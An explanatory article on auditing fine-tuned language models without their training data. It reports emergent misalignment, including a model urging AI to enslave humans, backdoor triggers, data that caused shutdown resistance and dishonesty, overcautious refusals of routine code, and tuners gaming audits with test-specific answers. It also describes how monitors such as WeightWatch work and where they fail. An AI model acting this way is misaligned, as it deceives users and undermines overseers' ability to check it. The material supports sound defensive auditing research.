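# Auditing fine-tuned models for unintended changes when the training data is withheld

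## What is the auditor looking for, and with what access?

Fine-tuning means further training an existing language model on a smaller, more specialised set of examples. Organisations use it to adapt a model to their needs because training one from scratch costs far more. Many publish the resulting model, sell it, or let customers send it prompts, without releasing the training examples. An auditor checking whether fine-tuning introduced a harmful behaviour then has to work from the model itself, usually by comparing it with the original model.

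Suppose a home-appliance retailer wants a chatbot for customer service. It downloads an open model, which is a file of several billion numbers, called weights, that anyone may copy. When a customer types a message, software cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers and multiplies these by the weights, layer after layer. The intermediate results are called activations. The last layer produces a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The software then converts the logits into probabilities. If ℓ_v is the logit of token v, its probability is exp(ℓ_v) divided by the sum of exp(ℓ_u) over all tokens u. The software uses these probabilities to pick the next token, adds it to the text and starts again.

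The retailer tunes the model on several thousand old support conversations. The training program calculates how probable each human agent's reply is under the model, then shifts the weights slightly to make that reply more probable. The base model is the model the retailer started from, even if it was already a finished chatbot.

The retailer publishes the new weights but keeps the conversations private, perhaps for ordinary reasons. The conversations contain customers' names, addresses and complaints, which privacy law may forbid it to share. Some examples may come from a vendor whose licence allows training but not redistribution. Choosing and cleaning the data was also much of the work, and a competitor who had the data could copy the product cheaply. Someone hiding a planted behaviour would also withhold the data, but so many honest tuners do this that secrecy alone is weak evidence of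 wrongdoing. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) report more than 3,000 downloadable fine-tunes of Llama-2 7B alone by July 2025, and note that training datasets often stay proprietary even when the weights are public.

### How harm gets into a fine-tune

Some unintended changes are accidental. Training examples contain patterns that nobody chose, and a model can learn them along with the intended lesson. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) collects cases from commercial models of late 2025. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to write routine code for a web shop, apparently because the request contained words like "voucher" and "invoice". The smaller Haiku 4.5, asked whether 5+8=13, replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 13. The developers wanted the models to refuse some requests and correct some errors, but not in these cases.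 For four of the seven models examined, all 75 prompts from an automated search for unwarranted refusals produced one. Because the search looks for failures, the result shows that they are easy to find, but not how often a customer would meet one.

One of the seven, Tülu 3, has fully public training data, and Murray and colleagues could trace many of its failures to particular patterns in that data. The retailer's auditor can't do this without the training data. Harmless data can also cause unintended changes. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which even small amounts of it made models less likely to refuse dangerous requests.

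At the other extreme, someone plants the behaviour, usually as a backdoor. The training examples pair a secret cue, called the trigger, with the unwanted behaviour, and the model acts normally until the trigger appears. In the typical case Zhong and Raghunathan describe, the trigger is a string of text that, when added to any prompt, makes the model drop its safety limits. A contractor who prepared the retailer's data could plant a backdoor without the retailer knowing.

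### Emergent misalignment

In a stranger case, the training examples look merely odd, or even ordinary, but the model's behaviour changes far outside their subject. Jan Betley of the nonprofit Truthful AI and colleagues discovered this by accident and published it in February 2025, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each paired with a reply that contained an undisclosed security flaw. The resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release on the version of the study published in *Nature*.

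Less predictably, the model also recommended that AI enslave humans, and it suggested muffins containing antifreeze to a user who was tired of their husband. On a selection of questions unrelated to code, about 20% of its answers were clearly misaligned. On a larger set the figure was 5.9%, and the original GPT-4o almost never gave such an answer. Betley's group called the effect emergent misalignment. Quanta Magazine also reports a follow-up at Imperial College London in which models tuned on bad medical or financial advice gave malicious answers 40% of the time.

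In the comparison runs, secure code did not produce the broad misbehaviour, and neither did insecure code with an educational framing, as *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises. The code in the educational version is nearly the same, so the implied intent seems to matter more than the code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) proposes that a small set of directions in the model's activations, present before any fine-tuning, carries the misbehaviour. Removing those directions from the activations during fine-tuning reduced misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to a model that had not been fine-tuned raised it to as much as 45.4%. If that is right, an auditor who searches the tuned model for something new could miss the change, because it may consist of heavier use of directions the model already had.

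These rates are less reliable than their decimals suggest. A second language model usually grades the answers, and in *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) measured misalignment rates from 3.7% to 12.9% on identical answers by changing the grader and the treatment of borderline scores. They also tuned a small Llama model on harmless but peculiar data. Training on unpopular aesthetic preferences produced 5.88% misaligned answers, and training on scatological themes produced 4.52%. The models and scoring differ from Betley's, so the similarity between 5.88% and the 5.9% above is a coincidence. But an auditor cannot tell from a rate of a few percent alone whether the data were harmful or just peculiar.

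Domingues and colleagues tried to put the measurement on firmer ground. They count as emergent misalignment only a rise in misaligned behaviour that fine-tuning causes, that appears outside the subject of the training data, and that does not come from a loss of ability. They tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and scored eight behaviours, among them deception and discrimination, before and after. For 12 of the datasets they trained a matched control as well, on the same prompts with decent answers, and the controls barely moved. Their score for each behaviour is

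Δ = (r_tuned − r_base) / (1 − r_base)

where r is the share of usable answers that show the behaviour. Zero means no change, and 1 means that the tuned model shows the behaviour every time. The division matters when the base model was already bad: a rise from 50% to 70% gives 0.4, while a rise from nothing to 20% gives 0.2.

The overall average shift ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. The same data can apparently change one model greatly and another hardly at all. However, the Ministral model also lost almost seven percentage points on ability tests, which may account for part of its score, and the training method for Qwen adjusted only selected weights, leaving much of that model's unusual architecture untouched. Each combination also had only one training run. More surprisingly, the eight models trained on the original insecure code averaged 0.00 on Betley's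 short list of questions, although their discrimination score rose by an average of 0.18, so an auditor who relied on those well-known questions would have missed the change.

The standard questions can also fail to detect misalignment that other prompts reveal. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversation, which is closer to what a real tuner's data would look like. On the standard questions, misalignment stayed below 0.4% in every mixture, even with 90% insecure code. When they added an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, the rate was 22.3% for a model trained on only 20% insecure code. They also revisited the educational version of the data, which had seemed harmless, and found substantial misalignment in GPT-4.1 once the test prompts resembled the training prompts.

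For the retailer, the analogous case might be a batch of conversations in which agents misled customers about refunds, mixed in with thousands of honest ones. The model could pass every general test and still misbehave when a refund comes up. This works much like a backdoor, in which a cue triggers a hidden behaviour, except that nobody put it there deliberately. An auditor who finds such a behaviour therefore cannot tell from the model alone whether anyone intended it.

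Reading the training data does not reliably reveal the unintended changes it will cause. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) cites a real case in which business-skills data used to train Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 made the model more dishonest, which came to light only after release. In the paper's own study, 21 machine-learning researchers read datasets and picked the behaviour each would cause from a list of eight. They picked one that the dataset did cause in 63% of trials, compared with 50% expected from guessing. A frontier model scored 86%, although much of its lead came from often answering "resisting shutdown", which two thirds of the datasets caused. The datasets came from a collection built to have surprising effects, so the effects of ordinary data should be easier to predict. Most of the datasets changed several behaviours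 at once, which is a reason to keep looking after finding one harm.

### Did it change, what changed, and does it matter?

People often confuse these questions. There is little point in asking whether the model changed, because the retailer paid for a change and almost certainly got one. A test that finds a difference in the weights or the answers shows only that fine-tuning took place, not that the behaviour of interest changed. In the Qwen3.8-27B runs of Domingues and colleagues, the added weights were active, but the rate of misaligned behaviour went only from 0.135 to 0.137.

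It is hard to work out what changed because fine-tuning can introduce wanted and unwanted changes together. The retailer's model will be politer, know the warranty terms and decline to talk politics, but it may also steer people away from refunds they are owed. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) describes the auditor's position similarly, with harmless quirks of style and possible backdoors in the same model and no list of either. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, warns that some comparison methods report features as new when the base model already had them in a slightly different form. It recommends treating every such finding as a hypothesis until someone tests it.

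An auditor can't tell whether a change is harmful just by comparing models. More refusals are an improvement if the model used to help with fraud, but a defect if it now refuses requests for voucher code. Pushing the extended warranty may be company policy, in which case the question is whether the company disclosed it. The auditor therefore needs some statement of what the fine-tune was for. It would also help to know how harmless fine-tunes of the same kind usually change a model, since unusual but harmless data changed the Llama model so much.

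### Access and its assumptions

Every comparison needs a base model, and the auditor may have to take the tuner's word for which one was used. If the retailer names a well-known open model but started from a stranger's fine-tune of it, the auditor will see two rounds of training mixed together and may blame the retailer for the stranger's work. If the retailer honestly names the stranger's fine-tune, but that model already contained a backdoor, the backdoor will be in both models and comparing them won't reveal it. Someone with both sets of weights can make a crude check of the claimed base. Fine-tuning usually moves weights only a little, so a difference about as large as the weights themselves suggests the wrong base. A small difference shows that the two models are related, but not that one was trained from the other.

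Even the right base model may already behave unacceptably. The starting models that Domingues and colleagues used showed deception at rates between 0.46 and 0.70 on the test items for it. If fine-tuning left those rates unchanged, an auditor comparing the models before and after would correctly find no change, but users would still get deceptive answers. An auditor who tested only the fine-tuned model would blame the tuner for all of the deception, including what was there before. Auditors need the comparison to find unintended changes, but whoever decides whether to deploy the model also has to consider the absolute level.

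The broadest access is to **both sets of weights**, which lets the auditor compute ΔW = W_tuned − W_base for each matrix. Zhong and Raghunathan show that multiplying ΔW by the activations entering a layer gives the change in that layer's output, so ΔW is informative even without the training data. This assumes that the two models share an architecture, so that their matrices line up. When they applied their method to the tuned weights alone, it worked perfectly on some models and close to randomly on others, so the base weights are worth having. An auditor with both sets of weights can also run both models and record their activations, logits and answers, so this access includes the narrower kinds.

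With **logits only**, the provider runs the model and returns its scores for each possible next token. Kocher and colleagues take the difference ℓ_tuned − ℓ_base for each token and look for tokens that the fine-tune consistently favours. This requires no access to the models' internals, but it does require scores from both models and a shared tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. The method would work much less well if the provider returned scores for only the top few tokens, because part of the signal lies among tokens that the model would rarely choose.

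An auditor who gets **text answers only** has the same access as anyone who uses the chatbot through a website. The auditor can send the same prompts to both models and look for systematic differences. Barez and colleagues describe a method in which another language model extracts, groups and summarises such differences over many pairs of answers. This comparison can reveal a behaviour only if at least one prompt triggers it, and the Python-string result shows how easily a set of prompts can fail to do so. It also assumes that the auditor is testing the same model that customers use, and a provider could replace that model overnight.

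An auditor with **only user reports** cannot query the model, so they cannot run a controlled comparison with the base model. They usually don't know how many conversations went well either. A harm is reported only if someone notices it, connects it with the chatbot and takes the trouble to complain. A customer whom the chatbot talked out of a refund may never realise that anything went wrong. The advantage of these reports is that they come from people who ask about things no tester thought of.

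## How do drug regulators find harms that nobody told them to look for?

Drug regulators have used voluntary reports of suspected harm since the 1960s. Clinical trials are too small and too short to reveal every rare or delayed reaction, and they often exclude patients with other illnesses, so regulators keep collecting evidence once a drug is on sale. A doctor, patient or manufacturer who suspects that a drug has harmed someone sends in a spontaneous report, which names the drug and the harm. Regulators call the harm an adverse event, whether or not the drug caused it. The World Health Organization's database, VigiBase, held more than 21 million reports from over 130 countries by the end of 2019, according to *Leveraging the Variability of Pharmacovigilance Disproportionality Analyses to Improve Signal Detection Performances* (Khouri, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021).

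About 2.7 million of those reports arrived in 2019 alone, far too many for anyone to read in search of unexpected harms, so software screens them first. Each event in the database carries a code from MedDRA, a standard medical dictionary, which lets a program check every pairing of a drug with an event, including pairings that no doctor has suspected. Regulators can therefore find harms they didn't choose to look for, as long as MedDRA's terms can describe them.

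### Reports without a denominator

The database does not show how often a harm happens. Twenty reports of liver injury might come from ten thousand users of a drug or from ten million, and many more cases may have gone unreported. To turn reports into a rate, an analyst would need to know how many people took the drug and what fraction of injuries were reported, and usually both numbers are missing.

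Analysts get round this by comparing a drug's reports with one another. Suppose n people take the drug, each suffers event Y with probability p_Y, and each suffers p_all adverse events of any kind on average. Suppose also that people report a fraction r of whatever happens. Then the share of the drug's reports that name Y is

(n × p_Y × r) / (n × p_all × r) = p_Y / p_all

The unknown n and r cancel, so the analyst can compare this share with the same share for other drugs. This method works only if people report Y as readily as they report everything else, and they often don't. Even when they do, the share describes the mix of a drug's harms, not their frequency.

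### The two-by-two table

The comparison needs only four counts. In an invented example, 1,000 reports mention drug X, and 20 of those also mention event Y. All other drugs together have 200,000 reports, and 1,000 of those mention Y.

| | Event Y | Other events | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug X | a = 20 | b = 980 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | c = 1,000 | d = 199,000 | 200,000 |
| Total | 1,020 | 199,980 | 201,000 |

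Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues (2024), in *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, set out the usual measures. The simplest is the proportional reporting ratio, or PRR, which divides the share of drug X's reports that name Y by the share for all other drugs:

PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)] = 0.02 / 0.005 = 4.0

The reporting odds ratio, or ROR, uses odds in place of shares:

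ROR = (a / b) / (c / d) = (20 / 980) / (1,000 / 199,000) ≈ 4.06

The PRR and ROR are close here because Y makes up a small share of the reports in both rows. They differ more when the event is more common. If Y made up half of one drug's reports and a quarter of the reports for all other drugs, the PRR would be 2 and the ROR would be 3.

The information component, or IC, starts from the number of reports one would expect if drug and event had nothing to do with each other. Drug X has 1,000 of the 201,000 reports, so it should get the same fraction of the 1,020 reports that name Y:

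E = (a + b)(a + c) / (a + b + c + d) = 1,000 × 1,020 / 201,000 ≈ 5.1

IC = log₂(a / E) = log₂(20 / 5.1) ≈ 2.0

An IC of 0 means the number of reports is as expected, and each additional unit means twice as many reports. Here there are about four times as many as expected.

Any of these numbers could be high by luck, so analysts set thresholds. For the ROR, they commonly require at least three reports and a 95% confidence interval whose lower end is above 1. For the PRR, they can use the same rule, or require a PRR of at least 2, at least three reports and a chi-square of at least 4 (chi-square measures how far the four counts differ from what chance would predict). For the IC, the lower end of the 95% interval (IC025) must be above 0. Drug X passes easily, with an ROR interval of about 2.6 to 6.4 and a chi-square of about 41. Regulators would call the drug-event pair a signal of disproportionate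 reporting.

The thresholds are conventions, and analysts combine them in different ways. *Comparison of safety of lecanemab and donanemab*, on two Alzheimer's drugs, counted an event as a signal only if it passed all four measures. *Co-Occurrence Patterns of Symptom and Functional Burden Associated with Tofacitinib and Upadacitinib*, on two arthritis drugs, required a positive IC025 and at least one of the other three. The same reports could therefore produce a signal under one rule but not the other.

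### Steadying the small counts

Trials miss rare events, and simple ratios are also least reliable for them. Suppose a new drug has only four reports and one of them mentions Y. Y then appears in 25% of the drug's reports, compared with 0.5% of reports for other drugs, so the PRR is 50. Without that one report, it would be 0. *Methods for drug safety signal detection* (Coste, Wong and colleagues, 2022), a systematic review of surveillance through health records, lists this instability, and the false alarms that come with it, as the main weakness of the PRR and ROR.

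The standard remedy is Bayesian shrinkage. The analyst begins by assuming that the new drug is no different from the rest, so that observed and expected counts should match. Each report then moves the estimate away from that assumption. A single report moves it only part of the way, whereas a large number of reports all but overrides the starting point. Harpaz, DuMouchel and colleagues, in *Toward multimodal signal detection of adverse drug reactions*, write the shrunken ratio for a report database as

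s = (N + 0.5) / (E + 0.5)

where N is the observed count and E the expected one. The logarithm of s to base 2 is the WHO's version of the IC. For the new drug, N is 1 and E is about 0.02, so the ratio falls from 50 to 2.9. For drug X it falls only from 3.9 to 3.7. The intervals around the two estimates differ even more. Under the same model the 95% interval for drug X's ratio starts at about 2.3, whereas for the new drug it starts at about 0.2, well under the 1 that would mean no association. So the lone report raises no signal.

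The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses a related method, the multi-item gamma Poisson shrinker, which uses the database to estimate how strongly to shrink the ratios. The usual threshold is a lower limit of at least 2 for the ratio. Any shrinkage delays detection, because a real harm with very few reports looks much like a coincidence until more arrive.

### From a statistical signal to a decision

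Cutroneo and colleagues insist on separating three terms that many published studies blur. A signal of disproportionate reporting is the output of a calculation. A signal is a judgement that a drug may well cause an event and that the possibility deserves checking. A risk combines the probability of a harm in the people who take the drug with the severity of that harm, and it can't be calculated from the two-by-two table.

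Reviewers validate a statistical signal by first checking whether the official product information already lists the event. A missing term doesn't prove that the reaction is new, because the product information may cover "subacute kidney injury" under "acute kidney injury". Clinicians then read the reports for the timing of the event relative to the treatment, the patient's medical history and the tests that led to the diagnosis, and consider whether the cases resemble one another. Much of this evidence is in the free-text narratives, which the public FDA database leaves out for privacy reasons, so an outside researcher may have to file a freedom of information request to get them.

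In the European Union, both companies and authorities detect and validate signals, according to *GVP Module IX*, a presentation by the European Medicines Agency. Confirmed signals go to the agency's safety committee, the PRAC, which decides how urgent each one is, assesses the evidence and makes a recommendation. The European Commission or a national authority makes the final decision. The outcome can be an urgent safety notice or the drug's removal from the market, as Noguchi, Tachi and Yoshimura (2025) note in *Is it appropriate to conduct a disproportionality analysis*.

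Even at the end of this process, the FDA's rule for safety-related label changes requires only reasonable evidence that the drug causes the event, not definitive proof. The agency approves hundreds of these changes a year. *A time-indexed reference standard of adverse drug reactions* (Harpaz, Odgers and colleagues, 2014) states that the agency's internal investigation can begin up to two years before the label changes.

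A high ratio doesn't necessarily mean a high risk. Suppose the maker of drug X reformulates it so that it causes less nausea, and the 980 reports of other reactions fall by half. The drug still causes Y as often as before, but Y now accounts for 20 of 510 reports, so the PRR rises from 4.0 to 7.8 even though the drug is safer. Cutroneo and colleagues report that when researchers compared these measures with risks from epidemiological studies, the correlations were moderate to weak and held only for certain kinds of reaction. They also cite a review of 100 published analyses, many of which overstated the causal link or used these measures to compare the safety of drugs. The lack of a signal doesn't show that a drug is safe either, since it may only mean that few people reported the event.

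### How well does it work?

To measure a method's accuracy, researchers need drug-event pairs where they already know whether the drug causes the event. The most widely used collection comes from the Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership (OMOP), a US research programme on drug safety methods. It has 165 pairs in which the drug does cause the event and 234 negative controls, in which it almost certainly doesn't. Researchers use the negative controls to measure how often a method raises a false alarm. The set covers 181 drugs and four events: heart attack, acute kidney injury, acute liver injury and bleeding in the upper gut.

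Khouri and colleagues tested the set in VigiBase. The ROR missed 59 of the 165 true pairs and flagged 17 of the 234 false ones, a detection rate of 64% and a false positive rate of 7%. The IC performed almost identically, missing 60 and flagging 16. The IC's shrinkage may have made so little difference because the database is large and the ROR requires three reports, which together remove most of the cases that shrinkage is meant to handle.

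They then repeated the analysis in six other ways that seemed just as defensible. The ROR results for some of them show how much depends on the choice:

| Reports used | True pairs missed (of 165) | False pairs flagged (of 234) |
|---|---|---|
| All reports in which someone suspected the drug | 59 | 17 |
| Same, but compared only with similar drugs | 86 | 39 |
| Only reports from the drug's first five years on sale | 99 | 8 |
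| Also drugs that the patient took but nobody suspected | 40 | 88 |

The five-year row is the most sobering, because regulators most want a warning during those years. By the end of them, more than half of all the pairs had too few reports to compute a ratio.

Comparing a drug only with similar ones made both kinds of error more common here. Cutroneo and colleagues suggest one reason is that if many cancer drugs damage the heart, the damage from any one of them looks normal within that group. But a narrower comparison can remove the effects of the illness itself. The study of the two arthritis drugs compared them only with other reports from arthritis patients, so that joint pain from the disease would not count against the drugs. Cutroneo and colleagues recommend starting with the whole database and using narrower comparisons as a check.

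For nearly 60% of the pairs, true and false alike, some of the seven analyses produced a signal and others did not. A researcher who wanted a particular answer could often find an analysis that gave it. But the median true pair produced a signal in five of the analyses, and the median false pair in none. For pairs close to the threshold, the estimated chance that a signal was genuine ranged from about 30% to 80%, depending on how many of the analyses agreed. It seems that model auditors could easily apply this lesson by choosing several reasonable comparisons in advance, running them and reporting all the results.

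Most other studies report accuracy as the area under the curve (AUC), which doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random true pair scores higher than a random false pair, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In the multimodal study by Harpaz, DuMouchel and colleagues, FDA reports alone reached 0.78 on the OMOP set. Adding insurance claims and web search logs raised this to 0.87 with the best of several methods for combining them. They had first dropped 40 of the negative controls, because earlier work suggested that some of these "false" pairs might be true. Results can be much worse with less data. *Combining a Pharmacological Network Model with a Bayesian Signal Detection Algorithm* used FDA reports from 2004 to 2009 and 158 of the OMOP pairs, and the IC scored only 0.615.

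All of these figures probably overstate how well the methods work, because the harms in the OMOP set were already well known. Once a warning becomes public, doctors look out for the event and report it more often, so a test on old harms partly measures the effect of publicity. To get closer to real discovery, Harpaz, Odgers and colleagues started with the 975 safety-related label changes they extracted from FDA announcements in 2013. They discarded those that weren't new or couldn't be tested cleanly, which left 62 newly recognised harms, and tested the methods on these and 75 negative controls. The AUC was 0.81 with all reports in the FDA database up to 2013, but 0.70 with only those available at the end of 2007, about five years before the labels changed, when the median newly recognised harm had just 11 reports.

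An AUC of 0.70 is well short of reliable, but still useful for a method that doesn't target specific harms. The multimodal study used the same new harms to estimate how early a warning could come. With false alarms allowed on 5% of the negative controls, reports combined with insurance claims and medical literature identified the harms an average of three and a half years before the label change. About 10% of the harms were undetectable at any false alarm rate. The test included only harms that regulators eventually recognised, and nobody knows how many they have never found.

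### What carries over to fine-tuned models

An auditor who wants to borrow these methods has to decide what plays the part of the drug, the event and the database. A natural set of correspondences is:

| Drug surveillance | Model auditing |
|---|---|
| Drug | Fine-tune |
| Adverse event | Changed behaviour |
| Rest of the database | Other fine-tunes of the same base model |
| Official product information | The tuner's statement of what the fine-tune is for |
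| Reference set of true and false pairs | Models with planted behaviours, and harmless fine-tunes |

The PRR can then be calculated in the same way as for drugs. Suppose the auditor sends a large batch of prompts to the retailer's chatbot, its base model and 200 other fine-tunes of that base. The auditor keeps the answers that differ noticeably from the base model's and sorts the differences by kind. If 20 of the retailer's 1,000 changed answers steer a customer away from a refund, against 1,000 of 200,000 for the other fine-tunes, the PRR is again 4.0. Popular base models already have a comparison group. Zhong and Raghunathan counted thousands of fine-tunes of Llama-2, for example. Choosing the group raises the same difficulty as with drugs. Other customer-service fine-tunes would be the fairest comparison, but if many retailers train their chatbots to discourage refunds, the behaviour will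 look normal among them.

The validation step may be the most useful part for auditors to borrow. If discouraging refunds had a high PRR, the auditor would know which conversations to read, and might find that the customers were simply outside the return period.

The analogy between drug regulation and model auditing is weakest where regulators rely on MedDRA, a long, agreed list of things that can go wrong with a body. No equivalent list exists for language models, so the auditor has to invent the categories. A harm that falls between two categories, or that the auditor files under "tone", will not show up in any table.

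In other respects the auditor is much better off than the regulator. An auditor who can query the model knows how many prompts went in and can therefore calculate how often it misbehaves, as Domingues and colleagues did. Those rates apply only to the test prompts, though, and customers may ask quite different things. The auditor can also rerun the model at will and compare it with the base model. A doctor can't observe the same patient both with and without a drug at the same time. The closest that drug researchers come is to compare a patient's medical records on and off the drug, as the multimodal study did with insurance claims, but between the two periods the patient grows older and the illness may get worse. Two models answering the same prompt differ only in their weights and in the randomness of picking tokens, and the auditor can reduce the effect of that randomness by asking many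 times.

A drug acts on the body in the same way whether or not anyone is monitoring it, although doctors may report more harms when it is in the news. A model, however, can learn to respond differently to prompts that look like a test, and a tuner who knows which prompts auditors send can train it to answer those well. This difference can also arise without anyone intending it, as the Python-string result of Dubiński and colleagues showed. More reports about a drug usually bring the estimate closer to the truth, at least if reporting habits stay the same. But if an auditor's prompts never trigger the behaviour, sending more of them only makes the auditor more confident in the wrong answer.

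## What can be read from the difference in weights?

The weight difference, ΔW, captures everything that fine-tuning changed, including behaviour that no test prompt has triggered. But it has as many numbers as the model itself, and no single number means much. Singular value decomposition (SVD) makes ΔW easier to interpret by splitting the change in each matrix into separate directions and ranking them by strength.

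Suppose a matrix had only four weights:

```
  W_tuned          W_base             ΔW
1.50  0.90       1.20  0.50       0.30   0.40
0.74  0.87   −   0.70  0.90   =   0.04  −0.03
```

The decomposition of the difference is

ΔW = 0.50 × (1, 0)ᵀ(0.6, 0.8) + 0.05 × (0, 1)ᵀ(0.8, −0.6)

The raised T turns a row into a column, and a column times a row gives a two-by-two matrix. The first term produces the top row of ΔW and the second term the bottom row. In each term, the row (0.6, 0.8) or (0.8, −0.6) is the input that the change responds to, the column is what the change adds to the output, and the singular value in front is its strength. Activations along (0.6, 0.8) get an extra 0.50 in the first output number, and activations along (0.8, −0.6) get an extra 0.05 in the second. Measured by squared size, the first direction makes up 99% of the change (0.2500 of 0.2525).

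The number of terms is the rank of the matrix. In a real model, the rank can be in the thousands, but many fine-tunes have a low rank by design. Developers often use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the base model and trains a small add-on called an adapter. The adapter is two thin matrices whose product is ΔW. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank-8 adapter has about 65,000 weights to train instead of 16.8 million.

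Zhong and Raghunathan give a simple reason why training might leave a few strong directions even without an adapter. A training step on one input changes a matrix by −η g vᵀ, where v is the input, g is the gradient (how the error changes with the output) and η is a small step size. If training repeats the same input, the steps add up to one column times vᵀ, which has rank one. A trigger that appears in hundreds of examples may come close to this case, but a slight change of tone learned from thousands of different conversations probably doesn't.

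### Watching for the directions in use

Their method, WeightWatch, relies on the structure of a layer. One part, attention, brings in information from earlier tokens, and another processes each token separately. Both add their results to a running list of numbers for each token, the residual stream, from which the model finally computes its logits. WeightWatch uses the last matrix of each part, because only these write to the residual stream. It works as follows:

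1. Decompose ΔW for both matrices in every layer and keep the 20 strongest output directions of each.
2. Run the tuned model on ordinary conversations. For every direction, record the lowest and highest cosine similarity with any token's activations. (Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.)
3. When the model is in use, flag any conversation in which a token falls outside a recorded range, then widen the range to include it.

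WeightWatch works without an example of the harm, and its false alarm rate has an upper limit. After n − 1 harmless conversations, the next one has a 2/n chance of setting a new high or low on a given range, so with t ranges the chance of a false alarm is at most about 2t/n. WeightWatch skips the last three layers and keeps separate ranges for the user's and the model's tokens, so a 32-layer model has 2,320 ranges. After 45,000 conversations, the limit is about 10%. The measured rates for the backdoored models were far lower, between 0.2% and 0.7%, presumably because one odd conversation tends to fall outside many ranges at once.

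The backdoored models refused harmful requests unless the prompt contained a trigger. Some came from other research groups, and Zhong and Raghunathan trained the rest. They report flagging 93% to 100% of triggered conversations, which holds for eight of their nine set-ups. In the ninth, an adapter-trained model, the figure was 67%. They suspected that its trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were too common in the ordinary conversations, but a version retrained with rarer words reached only 70%. An earlier batch of their own models, which a poor dataset had left partly incoherent, gave averages between 56% and 99%, so the success rate depends partly on how cleanly the backdoor was planted.

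In the models the researchers trained themselves, the backdoor took hold around training step 250, but the monitor was already flagging most triggered prompts at step 100. The monitor therefore seems to detect a phrase the model has been trained on, whether or not that phrase activates the backdoor yet.

WeightWatch was also tested on three models that had undergone unlearning, which is fine-tuning meant to remove particular knowledge. For a model trained to forget the Harry Potter books, it flagged 91% of questions about Harry Potter. For a model trained to respond to harmful requests with nonsense, it flagged 95% of those requests. For a third model, which had lost hazardous knowledge of biology and computer security, it flagged only 36% of the relevant prompts. False positive rates on ordinary conversations were between 0.7% and 1.8%.

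The researchers also tested cause and effect on the third model. When a token's activations went outside the range on some direction, they removed that direction from the activations. The model's score on hazardous biology questions rose from 31.2 to 56.2, compared with 63.7 before unlearning. This required narrowing the ranges until 8.5% of harmless conversations triggered the intervention, but the recovery is good evidence that these directions were suppressing the knowledge.

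All of these results are for individual conversations, so the false positive rate is the share of harmless conversations that the monitor flags. An auditor deciding whether to approve a model needs to know the share of harmless models that a test would wrongly reject. Even a harmless fine-tuned model will trigger some flags. If the retailer's chatbot handled 10,000 conversations a day, a rate of 0.5% would mean 50 false flags a day for someone to read.

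Zhong and Raghunathan say that the method can detect only behaviour that occurs in the traffic. Before release, nobody has typed the trigger, so the monitor has nothing to flag. After release, it could still protect the retailer by stopping the first customer who uses the trigger, so it is closer to monitoring a deployed model than to testing one before release.

### What it found in released models

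The directions can also guide an open-ended search before release. Zhong and Raghunathan compared the chat versions of OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B with their base models and ran each on the same million conversations. For each direction, they collected the conversations with the highest and lowest similarity. A language model summarised ten from each end in at most ten English words, and the researchers searched the summaries for keywords.

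Refusals came up in 5.5% of Llama's directions and 5.4% of Qwen's, but only 1.6% of OLMo's. Qwen had 26 directions about emoji, while the others had one or two. It was also the only one with directions about politics, some of them drawn from Chinese political essays. All three had directions for writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney. Nobody seems to have documented Qwen's frequent use of emoji before, but a test on 50 prompts where emoji would be appropriate confirmed it. Qwen used them in half of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%.

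Unlike the other two, OLMo has public fine-tuning data, so the researchers could check the summaries against it. They took 3,000 examples from each of its two training stages and had a language model sort them by topic:

| Topic | Share of training data (first stage / second stage) | Directions found |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 1.13% / 0.47% | 16 |
| Midjourney | 0.13% / 0.10% | 3 |
| Emoji | 0.13% / 0.07% | 1 |
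| Mathematics | 7.74% / 4.84% | 15 |
| Marketing | 5.77% / 3.71% | 2 |
| Politics | 3.74% / 1.74% | 0 |

The Midjourney result is encouraging because it suggests a topic can show up in the weights even when it makes up about a thousandth of the data. But 0.13% of 3,000 is four examples. Such requests may also be common in the conversations used for the search, which would explain why all three models had the direction.

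Politics was much more common in the data but left no direction in the weight difference. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that training on data doesn't always change behaviour, since OLMo remained poor at mathematics despite extensive training on it. That may be right, but it also means that no missed topic can count as evidence against the method, because one can always suppose that the model didn't learn it. They recommend checking behaviour instead, which is sensible, but an auditor has to suspect a particular change before checking for it.

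The summaries also lose information. For one Llama direction, two of the ten conversations were about Chinese politics and the other eight had little in common, so the ten-word summary mentioned only that the texts broke off mid-sentence. If a direction in the retailer's chatbot responded to refund disputes and various other things, its summary could likewise omit the disputes.

### Scoring a whole model

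A regulator or a buyer may want a single score for a model. In *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether Zhong and Raghunathan's decomposition could provide one. Its AUC was between 0.57 and 0.66 across four comparisons of harmful and harmless fine-tunes, and 0.46 on backdoored models, which is no better than guessing. The test was somewhat unfair because Bao, Zhang and colleagues had to modify the method, as their adapters changed different matrices from the ones WeightWatch uses.

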